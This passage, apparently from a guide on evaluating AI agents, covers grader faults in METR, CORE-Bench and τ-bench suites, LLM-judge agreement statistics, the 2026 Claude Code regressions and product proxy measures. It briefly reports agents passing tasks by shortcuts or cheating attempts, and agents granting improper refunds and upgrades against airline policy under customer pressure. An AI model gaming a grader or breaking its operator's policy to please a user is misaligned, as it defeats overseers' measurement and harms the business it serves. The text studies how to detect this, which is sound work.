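A further precaution is to test the grader with a reference solution that scores exactly what the task asks for. Some METR tasks told agents to reach a score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction and landed exactly on the score failed. A reference solution that did the same would have revealed the error to the task's author, while one that comfortably beat the score would have passed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 of that suite's 170 tasks and revised 53 others, generally because the description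 was confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to pass by a shortcut.

Even a careful reference solution can't show that the graders accept other correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench are a good example. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, reports that the model scored 42% with their own harness and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Corrections to nine tasks then raised the score to 95%, so grading faults explain only about a third of the total rise.

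The developers had run each task by hand three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from the three results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range contained only that number, so the grader rejected correct answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks were ambiguous. After checking by hand, the developers marked eight of Opus 4.5's answers correct, and they removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

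These faults were much less apparent when the developers built the benchmark and the best agents scored about 20%. They surfaced once an agent was good enough to solve the tasks by correct methods that nobody had planned for. So a team should recheck the tasks that a much stronger agent still fails, even if they passed inspection when they were new. The original results also hinted at a problem, because the older Opus 4.1 had scored 51% with the developers' harness, nine points more than Opus 4.5. When a newer and generally stronger model does worse, a team should suspect the test first.

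### Reading passes as well as failures

Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. The transcript of a failed trial shows whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Only transcripts of passed trials can reveal shortcuts and overly lenient graders.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts from 13 models on the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether each failure was fair, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight,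 and the other eight had database or grading errors.

Leaving out the faulty tasks raises the average pass^5, the chance of passing all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. From those averages, I calculate that the agents' pass^5 on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%.

The model judges were too inaccurate to replace the hand check. The researchers found that about a third of GPT-5's 35 flags and a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 33 flags were wrong.

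The judges were instructed to stop if a trial had passed. The method could therefore find unfairly hard tasks but not unfairly easy ones, so the corrected 40.0% may be too high. According to the CORE-Bench developers, *τ-bench* has counted empty responses as successes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a major bug in a harness for the same benchmark, found through log analysis only after the evaluations were complete.

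A team can read a random sample of passes instead of all of them. If one pass in ten is undeserved, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. *AI Evals* recommends reading at least 30 transcripts before asking a model to suggest problems, because the model's guesses can bias the reader. It then recommends continuing to about 100, or until new transcripts show no new kinds of failure. Kirgis and colleagues add that a team should count a suspicious behaviour separately among passes and failures. If nearly all the runs that attempt to cheat fail, the cheating doesn't inflate the score much.

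According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should in theory take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because runs need restarting and several people check the ones flagged as possible shortcuts.

### How 90% agreement can hide most failures

Teams commonly report how often a model grader agrees with people. Suppose the shop's grader judges whether replies explain the refund policy correctly, and an expert labels 200 of them.

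| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 176 | 4 | 180 |
| Expert fails | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

The grader agrees with the expert on 180 of 200 replies, or 90%, but it catches only 4 of the 20 bad replies. A grader that passed everything would also agree 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.24 here, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

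Real graders have shown the same pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on students' faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a grader with those rates would still agree with people about 91% of the time.

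Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have a similar weakness on at least one kind of task. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. When asked to choose the better sentence, models agreed with the majority of human judges 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. No model was better than a single human judge at detecting faulty pairs.

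If a team knows a grader's error rates, it can correct the pass rate. Let c be the share of good replies that the grader passes, d the share of bad replies that it fails, and t the true pass rate. Then

observed pass rate = tc + (1 − t)(1 − d)

t = (observed pass rate + d − 1) / (c + d − 1)

In the table, c is 176/180 and d is 4/20, so the observed rate of 96% becomes 0.16/0.178, or 90%, which matches the expert's labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this correction and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in c and d.

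The correction can't make up for a poor grader, because dividing by 0.178 also multiplies chance variation by 5.6. On a new set of 200 replies, a standard error of 1.4 points in the observed rate would become nearly 8 points in the corrected one. With c = 0.9 and d = 0.7, the multiplier is only 1.7. The rates c and d can also change as a team tunes its agent, so new versions need some new labels.

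### Validating a grader with three sets of labels

Under the three-way split described earlier, the shop could use 30 of its 200 labelled replies as examples in the grader's prompt, 85 as a development set for refining the prompt, and 85 as a test set for one final check. Between runs on the development set, the team reads the replies where the grader disagrees with the labels to see what to change.

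*AI Evals* recommends 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in each of the development and test sets. If only a tenth of replies are bad, a random sample of 85 would contain about eight or nine failures, so the team has to search for more. Adding these failures changes the overall agreement, which is another reason to report c and d separately. Even 40 failures give only a rough estimate. If the grader catches 32 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 65% to 90%.

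If the final check leads to more changes, the team needs a new test set. *AI Evals* also advises using a separate grader for each type of failure, and Anthropic suggests letting a grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

The expert's labels are imperfect too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently review 80 simulated conversations with an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The reviewers agreed on 90% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.61. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

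The same agent's automated check failed none of 100 conversations in which human review found 23 defects. No correction formula can recover the true failure rate from a check that never reports a failure. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote 114 notes about the agent mishandling a customer's cart or order confirmation. Its rubric had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The check used none of these categories and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

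### Comparing the pass rate with outcomes

Goodhart's own version of the law suggests checking next whether the pass rate still moves with something the team cares about. Suppose that over five releases the shop's pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of customers who write again about the same refund falls from 20% to 11%. Over the next three releases the pass rate reaches 95%, but that share stays at 11%.

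The old relation no longer holds, and the transcripts of those repeat contacts can help explain why. If the customers' requests resemble tasks that the agent passes, the graders are probably missing something. If they don't, the suite lacks the requests that now cause trouble. In its study of maintainers, METR made a similar comparison for code by checking whether patches that passed the tests were good enough to merge.

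Customers and seasons change between releases, so it is fairer to compare two versions by giving each to randomly chosen customers at the same time. Anthropic notes that such an A/B test can take days or weeks and needs enough traffic. It is also hard to tell from the results why one version did better.

### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes and says that at first neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems.

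On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced delay on most tasks. Users felt the loss of intelligence more than the tests suggested, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn, so Claude no longer had its reasons for what it was doing and repeated itself. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use did not catch the bug. An ordinary evaluation trial that starts in a new session and runs without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce the bug internally.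 Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions on the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

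A drop of that size is easy to miss. By the same calculation as earlier, a team needs about 3,800 trials of each version to reliably detect a fall from 70% to 67%. Anthropic doesn't say how large its suites were.

The main problem was that the evaluations covered too little. Nothing in the account suggests that Anthropic had tuned Claude Code to inflate these scores. But there is also a selection effect, because a team that accepts every change that saves time or money without lowering the pass rate will tend to collect changes that do damage the suite doesn't test for. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite for every change to the system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as the public.

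### Reporting more than one number

A single pass rate easily becomes a target and is hard to act on. *AI Evals* suggests reporting results by groups of related checks, and gives the example of an apartment-leasing assistant whose failures fell into conversation flow, handoffs to people and rescheduling. Results can be grouped this way as well as split into blocking and tolerable failures. The guide discourages complicated weighted scores because nobody can tell what a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 means for users.

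Some measures work best in pairs, where improving one by gaming it makes the other worse. If the shop rewards short conversations, it should also report how many customers have to write again, because that number will rise if an agent shortens conversations by ending them early. Both measures have to be sensitive enough. When Anthropic limited the length of Claude's replies, it was also watching their quality, but the quality tests it first used didn't detect the drop in quality.

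A report should also state the uncertainty in its results, some of which comes from the choice of tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. When METR revised its suite, its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The new figure lay within the old interval, but a reader who saw only the 138-minute estimate wouldn't have known that 214 was plausible.

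Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for public scores. The trail would include the disclosures described earlier, a statement of how much uncertainty remains, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, whose scores outsiders can't check.

The second score would have helped readers of SWE-bench results before OpenAI's audits led it to abandon two of those benchmarks. But a developer that has already seen its results can choose a clean subset that makes its model look better, so someone should choose the subset before the results are known. Publishing transcripts can also leak tasks. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page offers encrypted transcripts.

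### Product measures are proxies too

The product measures Husain and Shankar recommend, such as customer retention, are also proxies. People may keep using a bad product because switching is difficult. In the Claude Code case, most users kept the medium-effort default even after Anthropic added notices about the setting, so a count of who changed it would have suggested that users were content.

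Pleasing customers can also conflict with doing the job. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 *τ-bench* tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Some agents granted improper refunds, credits or upgrades. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. A company that tuned its agent for customer satisfaction could reward this behaviour.

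Product measures such as customer retention can't serve as the true goal, but they can still expose a misleading pass rate if their errors have different causes from the pass rate's. Memorising the suite's tasks raises an agent's pass rate but doesn't stop real customers from leaving. Retention becomes less useful as a check once the team starts tuning for it, for instance by making accounts harder to close. The shop can then compare retention with another measure, such as a monthly random sample of closed conversations in which an employee checks the payment records to see whether the right customer received the right amount.
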